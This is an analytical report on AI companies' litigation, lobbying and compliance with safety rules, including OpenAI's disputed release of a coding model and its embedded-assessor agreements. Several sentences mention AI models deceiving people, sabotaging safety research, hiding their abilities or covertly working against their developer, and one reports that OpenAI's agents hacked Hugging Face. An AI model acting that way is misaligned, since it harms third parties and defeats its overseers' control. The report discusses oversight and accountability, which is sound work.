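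Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side and added its own claim that the law denied people equal protection, because it made companies prevent unintended differences between groups but exempted efforts to increase diversity. On April 27 a judge suspended enforcement, and on May 14 a much weaker law replaced the original. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), the new law no longer requires risk-management programs or annual impact assessments. It still requires notices to consumers, and it gives people a right to correct their data and to have a human review a decision that goes against them.

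Colorado's leaders were already unhappy with the law when xAI sued, even though the sequence looks like a company using a lawsuit to wear down a legislature. xAI (2026) pointed out in its complaint that the governor and attorney general had asked for a delay in May 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that the attorney general then joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for the pause, because legislators might soon replace the law. No court had found anything wrong with the law, but the lawsuit may have hurried the legislature or strengthened those who wanted a weaker one.

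The court's order gave xAI 28 days after a replacement law to file a new complaint or seek an injunction, according to HR Dive (2026). EPIC's *Colorado legislature again amends landmark AI law* says the new law may make some or all of xAI's claims moot. The case was still open on June 1. The replacement would have given xAI most of what it wanted whether it cared only about delay or sincerely thought the old duties were unconstitutional, so we can't infer its motive from the outcome.

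The Justice Department's part raises a separate democratic problem. The Trump administration wants Congress to preempt state AI laws, but Congress has not done so. By joining a company's lawsuits, the administration can remove some of those laws one at a time without a vote in Congress. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department also filed in support of xAI in Minnesota. Joining these lawsuits is legitimate if the laws are unconstitutional, since a state has no right to enforce an invalid law. But the administration's preference for a single national rule doesn't make a state law invalid.

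### Anthropic against the Pentagon

In March 2026, after its dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk. The label allows the government to bar its contractors from using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon made two designations, each under a different statute, and Anthropic promptly challenged them in separate courts.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
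|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Early ruling | Suspended the label in March | Refused to suspend it in April |
| Later ruling | For Anthropic, in August | For the Pentagon, 2–1, in September |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |

The California court found that the label didn't meet the statute's requirements and that the Pentagon had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking about AI policy. The appeals court in Washington interpreted a different statute, which covers the risk that someone will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that the statute required malice. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so Anthropic's reasons didn't matter. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain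 Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that it was enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

The courts split partly because the statutes differ, but they also disagreed about whether officials had retaliated in what was essentially one dispute. Anthropic's victory in California doesn't remove the other label. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

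This is the clearest example of a company defending its own rights. The government singled out Anthropic, and a win would not free any company from a duty to the public. Anthropic also has a large financial motive, since it says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business, but people may defend their rights for money. Losing one of the cases doesn't mean the company was wrong to bring it. A military might reasonably worry, as the Pentagon does, about a supplier that can change software it depends on. But the Pentagon could address much of that concern by buying from another company, and the label also restricts what its contractors may buy.

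Even if Anthropic won completely in court, legislators would learn only that the government had treated the company unlawfully, not whether its draft bill is any good.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit by Musk, a co-founder who accused it of abandoning its charitable mission. OpenAI used the case to send subpoenas, legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. Six had no part in the case, according to Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit*. The seventh, Encode, had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and was campaigning for California's SB 53.

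A sheriff's deputy delivered OpenAI's subpoenas to Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, at his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* quotes an account of the requests, which included documents about any role Musk had in founding Encode and any messages between Encode and Musk or Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin said there were none. In Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*, Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog The Midas Project, described broader demands. He said OpenAI wanted to know about every former employee, congressional office and potential investor his group had spoken to. Johnston later said that insurance brokers had refused to cover his group because of news about the subpoena.

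Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that the company was intimidating anyone. In The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he said OpenAI wanted to preserve evidence and find out whether competitors were behind its critics. He also said that it is standard for a sheriff to deliver subpoenas, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but had only submitted comments on harmonizing it with other standards.

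Kwon's explanation justifies some of the questions. Encode had supported Musk's side in court, so OpenAI could reasonably ask whether Musk was paying Encode. It doesn't justify asking Johnston to name every congressional office he had contacted, because a conversation with a senator's staff would reveal little about Musk's money. Johnston said he would have denied any funding from Musk if OpenAI had simply asked. OpenAI didn't have to take his word for that, but it could have limited its demand to records of donations and messages from Musk. The breadth of the requests is good evidence that OpenAI used legal process against critics, though it doesn't prove what OpenAI's lawyers intended.

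X Corp., Musk's social media company, went further and sued nonprofits that had studied hate speech on its platform. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed the case, writing that it was meant to punish the defendants for their speech. Appeals judges also seemed doubtful of X Corp.'s claims, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. OpenAI's conduct is easier to defend because Musk had sued it and it needed evidence for the case.

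### Legal immunity under Noerr-Pennington

US law protects most of this conduct. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), trucking companies sued railroads under antitrust law for campaigning for laws against trucks. The railroads had presented much of their publicity as the work of independent groups. The Supreme Court held that companies don't violate antitrust law by trying to influence legislation, even if they deceive the public and want to hurt their competitors. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) extended this immunity to lobbying executive officials, and a 1972 case extended it to lawsuits. Lower courts have since applied the Noerr-Pennington doctrine to many claims outside antitrust law.

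A company loses this immunity if its petition is a sham. For a single lawsuit, the Supreme Court's test, from *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993), has two steps:

1. The lawsuit must be objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to win.
2. If it is, the court asks whether the company was trying to hurt a competitor through the legal process itself, for example by its cost, instead of through the result.

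If a court finds a reasonable basis for the lawsuit, it never reaches the second step. The company in the earlier example would probably keep its immunity even if it had a 20% chance of winning and sued only for the delay. Some courts are less forgiving when a company files a long series of lawsuits without caring whether any of them has merit.

The bar for calling a lawsuit abusive is also high outside Noerr-Pennington, for example when a winning defendant asks for legal fees. xAI lost a trade secrets case against OpenAI, which then asked for $1 million in fees. *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit* (Konnath, 2026) reports that the judge refused because xAI's claims were not "objectively specious".

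The protection is this generous because people with honest claims would be afraid to sue if companies had to pay damages whenever a judge disliked their motives. The law therefore tolerates some wrongful lawsuits to protect legitimate ones. The Court in *Noerr* called the railroads' deception "reprehensible" and still protected it. So a company's immunity from damages is not evidence that it acted well, or that legislators should trust it to help draft a rule.

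The doctrine is also little help to a small nonprofit that receives a subpoena. A judge can narrow or cancel an unreasonable one, but the nonprofit first has to pay a lawyer to challenge it.

### Drafting while suing

Legislators shouldn't exclude a company from drafting just because it has defended its rights or challenged a law's validity. If they did, companies would have to give up legal protection to take part, and officials could write unlawful rules with less fear of a challenge. A company that explains a constitutional defect in a bill also gives legislators useful evidence, especially if they can still fix the bill.

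But a company can also use the threat of a lawsuit to pressure legislators, much as Amazon used its threat to stop expanding in Seattle. It might tell a state with few lawyers that it will sue unless it gets the wording it wants. Such a threat would be just as useful to the company if the law had no legal defect, whereas a sincere warning would identify the defect and propose a fix that keeps the law's purpose. Legislators can ask their own lawyers whether the defect is real. They can also ask a company that helps draft the law to raise its objections before the vote, and be wary if it later attacks wording it proposed.

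The scope of a company's legal claim also matters. xAI is arguing for a standard that could endanger most laws requiring AI companies to disclose anything. It may testify about what a disclosure law would cost, but a legislator has good reason not to let it help write one. No company is entitled to help draft a law, so that refusal wouldn't be a punishment. Taking away a contract or a license because the company had sued would be a punishment, and would resemble the retaliation that the California court found in Anthropic's case.

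Using legal process against critics damages a company's claim to a role in writing rules more than challenging a law does. Legislators can safely let a company help draft a rule only if outsiders are free to tell them what is wrong with the draft. A nonprofit that expects OpenAI to demand records of its conversations with Congress may talk to Congress less, and legislators would then hear less about the flaws in OpenAI's proposals.

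## What does earnest compliance require?

A company that loses a lawsuit against a rule, or never brings one, still has to decide how to obey it. *Earnest compliance* here means obeying a rule in a way that serves its purpose and being candid with those who enforce it. No established theory has that name, but legal scholars and philosophers have worked out most of the idea, often by studying companies that did the opposite.

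### Creative compliance and the spirit of a rule

In *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, Doreen McBarnet (2001) describes four ways to respond to a tax bill. Some people pay willingly, some complain but pay, and some break the law by hiding their money. Those with good lawyers may rearrange their affairs so that the tax no longer applies to them, which McBarnet calls *creative compliance*. They follow the wording of the law while defeating its purpose, and can say they did nothing illegal.

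British companies did this with their debts in the 1980s. A parent company had to include its subsidiaries in its accounts, so that it couldn't hide losses in them. Another company counted as a subsidiary if the parent owned more than half of its equity or controlled who sat on its board. A parent could therefore split the shares equally with its bank, let each side appoint half of the directors, and give its own directors two votes each. It then controlled the board's decisions, but the other company's debts stayed out of its accounts. In 1989 Parliament adopted a much broader definition based on actual control. Companies responded by forming 50–50 joint ventures and claiming that neither partner had control.

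McBarnet concludes that better drafting alone can't end creative compliance, because creative compliance also depends on an attitude to law as "a material to be worked on". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a different attitude, the *internal point of view*. Shapiro explains in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* that people take this view of a rule when they accept it as a standard for their own conduct and for criticizing others. Hart contrasted such people with the "bad man" imagined by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who obeys only to avoid punishment.

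Someone can accept a rule in Hart's sense without thinking it morally right. People may accept rules out of tradition or long-term self-interest, and a judge may apply the law just to earn a salary. We can therefore apply the idea to companies without finding out whether they have a conscience. We can check whether a company follows the rule when punishment is unlikely, and whether it treats criticism of its breaches as justified. But someone can sincerely accept a rule and still read it far too literally, and a rule may not cover the case at hand.

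The philosophers Joseph Heath and Wayne Norman suggest that where the law leaves a market failure uncorrected, managers should act roughly as if the missing rule existed. *Professionalism, Agency, and Market Failures* (von Kriegstein, 2016) summarizes their reasoning. They reason that governments regulate markets largely to correct market failures, such as pollution that harms people who had no part in the sale, or dangers that buyers can't see, but that law is too blunt and slow to correct them all. Heath bases managers' duties on economic efficiency, though Norman points out that governments also regulate for other legitimate reasons. Frontier AI has both kinds of failure, since strangers would bear much of the harm from a catastrophe, and customers can't see most of what a developer's tests found.

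A manager might object that loyalty to shareholders forbids such sacrifices. Von Kriegstein replies that an agent may do only what the person they act for may do, so shareholders can't escape their own obligations by hiring a manager. *What's the Point of Efficiency?* (2024) raises a stronger objection, arguing that in real markets Heath's approach demands either too much or too little. The approach also has a democratic weakness, because a company that imagines the ideal law and follows it is again deciding policy for everyone else. Earnest compliance needs only a narrower version, in which the company applies the principles behind an existing rule to cases the rule leaves open.

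### How companies come to define the law

Vague rules create loopholes, and the sociologist Lauren Edelman argues that they can also let companies' own ideas of compliance become what the law means in practice. The Civil Rights Act of 1964, for example, banned discrimination at work without spelling out what an employer had to do to prevent it. Employers set up antidiscrimination offices and grievance procedures, and these spread until they seemed normal. Lawyers and judges then began to treat them as proof of compliance, even though many of the offices were what Edelman calls *symbolic* structures, with no real authority to change anything.

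*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) tested part of this theory on a representative sample of federal court opinions from the first 35 years after the act. In some cases, the judge inferred that an employer hadn't discriminated because it had certain policies or offices, without examining whether these were adequate. Employers were much more likely to win those cases. The pattern was especially strong in opinions by liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favor employees more. The study shows that judges were often willing to rely on a policy without asking whether it worked. It can't fully show that the policies swayed the judges, because a judge who had already decided for the employer might have cited its policy as an extra reason.

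Safety frameworks could lead to the same result. A law may require a developer to test for catastrophic risks but let the developer decide which results are alarming. If most developers choose a similar lenient threshold, a court might later accept it as the meaning of reasonable care. The companies would then have made law without a mandate from any legislature. Regulators can resist this by defining terms themselves, so *Beyond Endogeneity* (2014) studies how regulators and firms together shape what a rule means.

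### A borderline test result

Suppose a developer's published framework requires extra safeguards before the developer releases any model with "high" biological capability, defined as the ability to give a novice significant help with making a biological weapon. In practice, the developer counts a model as "high" if it correctly answers at least 60% of 600 laboratory questions.

A new model scores 58%. With 600 questions, chance alone could easily move the score by four points in either direction, so the model's true score may be above the line. The testers had also switched off web search, which customers will be able to use. The safeguards would delay the release by six weeks, and a rival is about to release a similar model. The table compares four things the developer could do.

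| Response | What the developer does | What it tells the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Repeats the test with search on, gets 63%, hides this and releases the model without safeguards | The model scored 58% |
| Creative compliance | Sells search as a separate product, so that it never has to test "the model" with search | The model scored 58% |
| Literal compliance | Runs the test once, as the framework describes it, and releases the model | The model scored 58% |
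| Earnest compliance | Repeats the test with search on, and adds the safeguards unless the new score is clearly below 60% | Both scores, the margin of error and the reasons for its decision |

A regulator who sees only the reported score can't tell evasion, creative compliance and literal compliance apart. Evasion violates the framework and involves a lie. The creative developer may have done nothing unlawful, but it separated search from the model for the same reason British companies split their shares with a bank.

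The literal developer is harder to judge. It didn't arrange the result, and it can argue that a threshold is useless if people reopen it whenever a score comes close. That would be a good defense if a public agency had chosen 60% after considering the margin of error and the effect of search. But here the developer wrote the test, and it knows both a specific reason the test may understate the danger and that the regulator can't discover this from the score.

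Earnest compliance doesn't always lead to the stricter outcome. If the model had scored 49% with search on, the developer could reasonably have released it without the extra safeguards. It would still have to report both scores, so that others could disagree with the decision.

### Six duties and how to check them

Outsiders can't observe a company's sincerity, so each duty of earnest compliance needs a test that relies on conduct.

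A company should interpret unclear terms according to their purpose. One borderline decision is weak evidence of whether it does so, but a log of many can be strong evidence. Suppose a developer has had ten close results, each equally likely to be judged either way, and has decided every time that the model wasn't "high". An impartial process would produce that record only about once in a thousand times.

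A developer should also volunteer unfavorable information and put it where people will use it. British company law required accounts to give "a true and fair view". Banks and analysts relied on the numbers in the accounts, so misleading numbers could deceive them even if the notes described the company's real position. Some people nevertheless argued that such notes satisfied the law. A developer meets the higher standard if the regulator hears bad news from the company before hearing it from a journalist or a leaker, and if the company includes that news in its main report, not only in an appendix.

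Earnest compliance requires money and staff with authority. Laufer warns in *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance* that some companies buy just enough compliance to shift liability away from themselves. They then have less reason to be careful, and can blame any crime on a "wayward" employee. Company cultures resist exhortation from the top, according to the legal scholar Donald Langevoort in an abstract published in Ethical Systems' *Cultures of Compliance with Donald C. Langevoort*, so a chief executive's speeches about safety are also poor evidence of earnest compliance. Better evidence would be that safety staff have delayed or changed a release over management's objections, and kept their jobs and budget afterwards.

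People who report problems need protection, because regulators often lack the staff to find the problems themselves. Parker (2021), in *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance*, gives the example of a celebrity chef who underpays workers across a chain of restaurants. An inspector might not be able to audit every restaurant's books, but employees and unions can expose the underpayment and ask banks and customers to withdraw their support. To check whether an AI company protects people who report problems, one could find out what has happened to each of them a year after their report, and whether exit agreements let former employees speak to regulators. If a company has no reports, it may have no problems, or its employees may be afraid to report them.

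When a regulator or court rules against a company, the company should comply with the decision while it appeals. If the regulator decided that the borderline model was "high", the developer would add the safeguards and argue about the threshold afterwards. If obeying would make the appeal pointless, as with an order to publish a trade secret, the company can ask a court to suspend the order. Earnest compliance then requires it to obey if the court refuses.

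Finally, a company shouldn't secretly undermine a rule that it publicly supports. Requests for clarity can undermine a rule, as open opposition can. In the 1980s British courts began to judge tax schemes by their substance instead of their legal form. According to McBarnet, the tax authority then responded to lobbying by negotiating with lawyers' and accountants' professional bodies over how far it would apply the new approach. Checking for something similar would mean comparing a developer's public statements with the private requests that it and its trade associations make to officials. Publishing the requests would make this easy.

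Most of these tests require records that only the company has. An outside assessor with continuing access inside the company, known as an embedded evaluator, could apply several of the tests if the company couldn't suppress the findings.

### Obeying a rule while opposing it

A company may obey a rule while campaigning to repeal it. On Hart's account, people can accept a rule as a standard while considering it morally objectionable. Citizens do much the same when they pay a tax in full and vote for a party that would abolish it. The company has to campaign openly, and it shouldn't make compliance needlessly slow and expensive so that it can cite the expense as a reason for repeal. Regulators could detect inflated costs by comparing them with those of other companies under the same rule.

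Von Kriegstein thinks companies should generally obey even a bad law, provided it is legitimate and not egregiously unjust. Otherwise each company would in effect have a veto over any law it considered mistaken. A law that ordered a developer to help persecute the government's political opponents would be egregiously unjust, and the developer should refuse. It should refuse openly, because courts and voters can't judge disobedience they don't know about.

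Poor drafting raises a different problem, because a company could use a rule's purpose as an excuse to ignore its text. Suppose the law requires a test that the developer considers useless. The developer might skip it, spend the money on a better test, and argue that this serves the law's purpose. It may well be right about the tests, but a company that can exempt itself whenever it sees a better way is deciding for itself what the law requires. A safer principle is that a company may use a rule's purpose as a reason to do more than the text requires, but not less. The developer should run both tests and ask the regulator for an exemption from the required one.

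Legislators can make exceptions to this principle. British company law required directors to depart from a specific accounting rule when following it would give a false picture. Parliament had told them to do this, so they weren't exempting themselves.

### Is purpose too vague a guide?

Critics of purpose-based rules argue that nobody can know in advance what they require, and that officials can apply them retroactively or arbitrarily. The British accounting standard requiring companies to report the substance of their transactions took nine years and four drafts, partly because of such criticism. McBarnet takes the worry about uncertainty seriously, but notes that regulators turned to broad principles because companies had abused specific rules.

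She also shows that principles tend to turn back into rules. Companies ask officials how they will apply a principle, and the examples in the resulting guidance become new boundaries to work around. Court decisions can have the same effect. In *Ramsay*, a British case about an artificial tax loss, the judges looked past the legal form of a series of transactions that canceled one another out. They observed that the transactions were "all over by lunch" and had no business purpose. Designers of later schemes spread the transactions over more time and carefully recorded a business purpose in the minutes.

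Enforcers may also hesitate to use a broad power. A British panel that reviewed company accounts announced in the early 1990s that it would act against misleading accounts even if they were technically correct. By 2001 it had never used its power to override the specific rules to do so. It worried about losing in court and thought the power might be too blunt.

These are strong objections to fining a company solely for violating the spirit of a rule, because people should be able to tell beforehand what will get them punished, but they are weaker objections to a company using a rule's purpose to guide its own conduct. A company that is unsure what a rule requires can ask the regulator, or choose the more cautious reading and explain why. A frontier developer has even less excuse when it wrote the unclear terms itself. If "significant help" is unclear in its framework, it can define the phrase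 more precisely before the next test and publish the change.

The objection that laws have several purposes is harder to answer. An AI safety law may also aim to protect innovation, so the developer could cite that aim as a reason to release its borderline model. But that aim explains why only the most dangerous models need extra safeguards, and it gives the developer no reason to underestimate how dangerous a particular model is. Sometimes two readings will still seem equally faithful to the law. The developer may then choose either, as long as it tells the regulator that it had a choice.

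### Does compliance earn authority?

Suppose a developer performed all six duties for ten years. Regulators would have good reason to trust it more and, following Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, to start with persuasion if it broke a rule. Legislators could also give more weight to its evidence, because it had reported bad news before.

The developer still wouldn't have gained a right to make rules. Everyone subject to a law has a duty to obey it, and doing one's duty doesn't normally bring power over others. A taxpayer who has always obeyed the tax code has no special claim to write it. A law-abiding company would find Estlund's question to the expert, "what makes you boss?", just as hard to answer.

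Earnest compliance strengthens the legitimacy of the law. It supports the law's input legitimacy because voters get more of what their representatives enacted, and its output legitimacy because the law works better. This is a reason for a company to respect the legislature's decision, but it doesn't transfer the legislature's authority to the company.

If a legislature delegates part of its work, it is sensible to choose a company with a good record. But a good record, like expertise, is only a reason to choose the company and doesn't entitle it to take part. A bad record matters more. Legislators have good reason to keep a company with a history of creative compliance away from drafting, since it has shown that it would exploit any gaps it knew about in the text.

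Parker offers a better argument for earned legitimacy. In her view, regulation becomes more democratic when unions, campaigners and other outsiders can challenge what a company does and how the regulator treats it. She calls a company open to such influence an "open corporation". A developer that let outsiders contest its safety decisions would have a stronger claim to legitimacy than one that merely obeyed. However, its openness would be fragile if management could withdraw it at any time, much like the kindness of Pettit's slave owner. Parker therefore wants the state to oversee companies' internal systems. Once a law guarantees outsiders the power to object, the company can't take that power away, but the legitimacy then comes from the law and the people who use the power.

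A regulator's trust in a developer has to remain conditional. If the regulator inspects a trusted developer less often, it will probably find fewer problems, and the developer's record will look better whether or not its conduct has improved. A good record can justify lighter penalties for honest mistakes, but the regulator should continue to make some unannounced checks so that the developer doesn't gradually become the judge of its own compliance.

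## How well does the companies' record match that standard?

Outsiders know far more about how well OpenAI has met the six duties of earnest compliance than about how well Google, Meta or xAI has, partly because OpenAI has published more and had more public trouble.

### The promises of 2023

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, for example, to test models before release, to report what the models could and couldn't do, and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for public evidence that the companies had kept these commitments.

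The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. One was whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety team. To earn that point, a company's documents had to name such a team and indicate that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only material the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

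OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77%, Microsoft with 73%, and Amazon and Meta with 67% each. The average across the sixteen companies was 53%. Apple, which signed last, scored 13%. xAI was not among the sixteen.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The average score was 17% according to the abstract and 22.9% according to the results section, but the individual company scores listed in the results fit the lower figure. The next weakest area, at 34%, was rewarding outsiders who find and report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, and only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering trust and safety teams. The two companies with the highest totals therefore had no public evidence of meeting the indicator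 closest to the duty to give safety staff authority.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and describing security in detail may help thieves. The scoring could also be generous. Companies that made no audio or images automatically earned the points for labeling AI-generated audio and images. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, even though, as Wang and colleagues note, the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. Nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments. OpenAI's 83% is decent evidence that it publishes a lot, but weaker evidence of whether it keeps its promises.

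The scores are also two years old, and some of these promises are now legally binding. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow their own safety frameworks or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Five of the sixteen companies also signed the White House accord of September 2026. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

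Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments state what evidence would show that companies had kept them, and let the public verify it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord adds an outside auditor but no common testing method, so two companies could both pass their audits after very different tests.

### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

In February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its published safety plan. Within days the Midas Project, the watchdog group OpenAI had subpoenaed in 2025, accused the company of releasing the model without safeguards the plan required. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported both sides.

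The Midas Project was asking about safeguards against the model itself deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The dispute isn't about the separate safeguards against criminals who misuse the model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company had trained the model to refuse requests such as stealing passwords, and that automated monitors sent suspicious traffic to a weaker model.

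OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the Midas Project had misread it. OpenAI interprets the framework as requiring these extra safeguards only if a model combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It had given this interpretation in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI concluded from indirect tests and its experts' judgment that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability.

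Nathan Calvin of Encode, another group that OpenAI had subpoenaed, saw no ambiguity in the same documents. The Midas Project added that an older and weaker OpenAI model had already topped public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Neither critic is neutral, but anyone can check their argument against the published text.

Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the company handled uncertainty inconsistently. In its safety report, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the "high" threshold for cybersecurity, but treated the model as high anyway. It also lacked a definitive test for autonomy, but assumed the model didn't have that ability. The cautious assumption about cybersecurity required safeguards that OpenAI already had, while the assumption about autonomy let it avoid safeguards that it apparently hadn't put in place. If the extra safeguards are meant to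 contain a model that might act against its developer, doubt about the model's autonomy is a reason to use them.

The timing also counts against OpenAI. It wrote the framework and could have clarified the wording months earlier, but it published the narrower reading with the model that benefited from it. On this evidence, OpenAI at best complied with the letter of the framework. However, it did disclose its reading, which allowed critics to challenge it, and a single case is weak evidence of how OpenAI usually resolves close calls.

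No regulator or court has publicly decided who was right. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and no fine or lawsuit under SB 53 over this model appears to have followed. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. In the Codex case, the public can't tell whether anyone has verified the company's claims.

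### A separate document for regulators

On May 28, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices correspond to SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. It describes how the company assesses and reduces risks from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and how it handles security, incidents, advice from outside experts and changes to the framework.

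Such a document can support good-faith compliance. It lets a regulator see how OpenAI meets a particular duty without searching through safety reports and blog posts, and it shows employees which internal practices the law depends on.

But OpenAI now has two frameworks. It says the older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law, while the new one applies the "relevant parts" to specific legal obligations. If a court decided that SB 53 makes only the new document binding, the attorney general could no longer fine OpenAI for breaking a promise that appears only in the old one. OpenAI may not intend this, and there are innocent reasons to keep a legal document short. It could remove the doubt by saying it considers itself legally bound by both. Its announcement also doesn't mention the Codex dispute, though it would have been a natural place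 to explain how the company will resolve unclear terms in future.

### What can outside assessors see and publish?

Records inside the companies could settle many of these questions, and in autumn 2026 two developers gave outsiders some access to them. The first was Anthropic, which in October gave six employees of the nonprofit evaluator METR office space, company computers and internal tools like those its own risk teams use. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff may talk to the METR employees as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models.

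Altman had promised on September 12 that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the terms. The OpenAI entries come mostly from announcements that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and the point about delays comes from OpenAI's post *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

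| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | A narrower topic for each assessor |
| Conversations with staff | Allowed, apart from the excluded subjects | Apollo needs OpenAI's approval for each person |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
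| Delay | METR needs no prior approval to publish | OpenAI can request one |
| Veto | None | No general veto, but Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

Anthropic lets METR say whether it thinks the company's redactions were justified, and OpenAI lets Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI has also agreed not to ask Apollo to redact a finding simply because it is unfavorable.

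The rule about conversations restricts Apollo more. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team has been ignoring alerts from a monitoring system. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal, but readers may never learn what the engineer said. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since an engineer can be mistaken, but Apollo could instead publish the claim as unconfirmed alongside OpenAI's reply.

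If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo with a concern, Apollo's team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to more people and that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of assessment.

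Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the question in the Codex dispute. METR will look for misbehavior in one large training run, a narrower task than it had proposed. Apollo will ask whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers understand what happens inside the models. Mowshowitz still welcomes the agreements as a voluntary first step.

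Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve individual members of an assessor's team. The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the article's criticism. OpenAI's program is useful research, but it doesn't yet fulfill Altman's promise.

Anthropic's arrangement comes closer to an embedded evaluator that could test earnest compliance, because the company can't suppress an unfavorable conclusion. But it covers only METR. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, still need the company's approval to publish. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier lab, and that large banks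 get whole teams of resident examiners. An earlier METR investigation supports his argument. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers got six days on site. They had so much to review that they gave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered much worse than a person's.

Google and Meta have also given METR access to their most capable internal models, though for a shorter exercise. They did so in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenAI in February and March 2026, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

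### Three fired researchers

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the company cited a "breach of trust". OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

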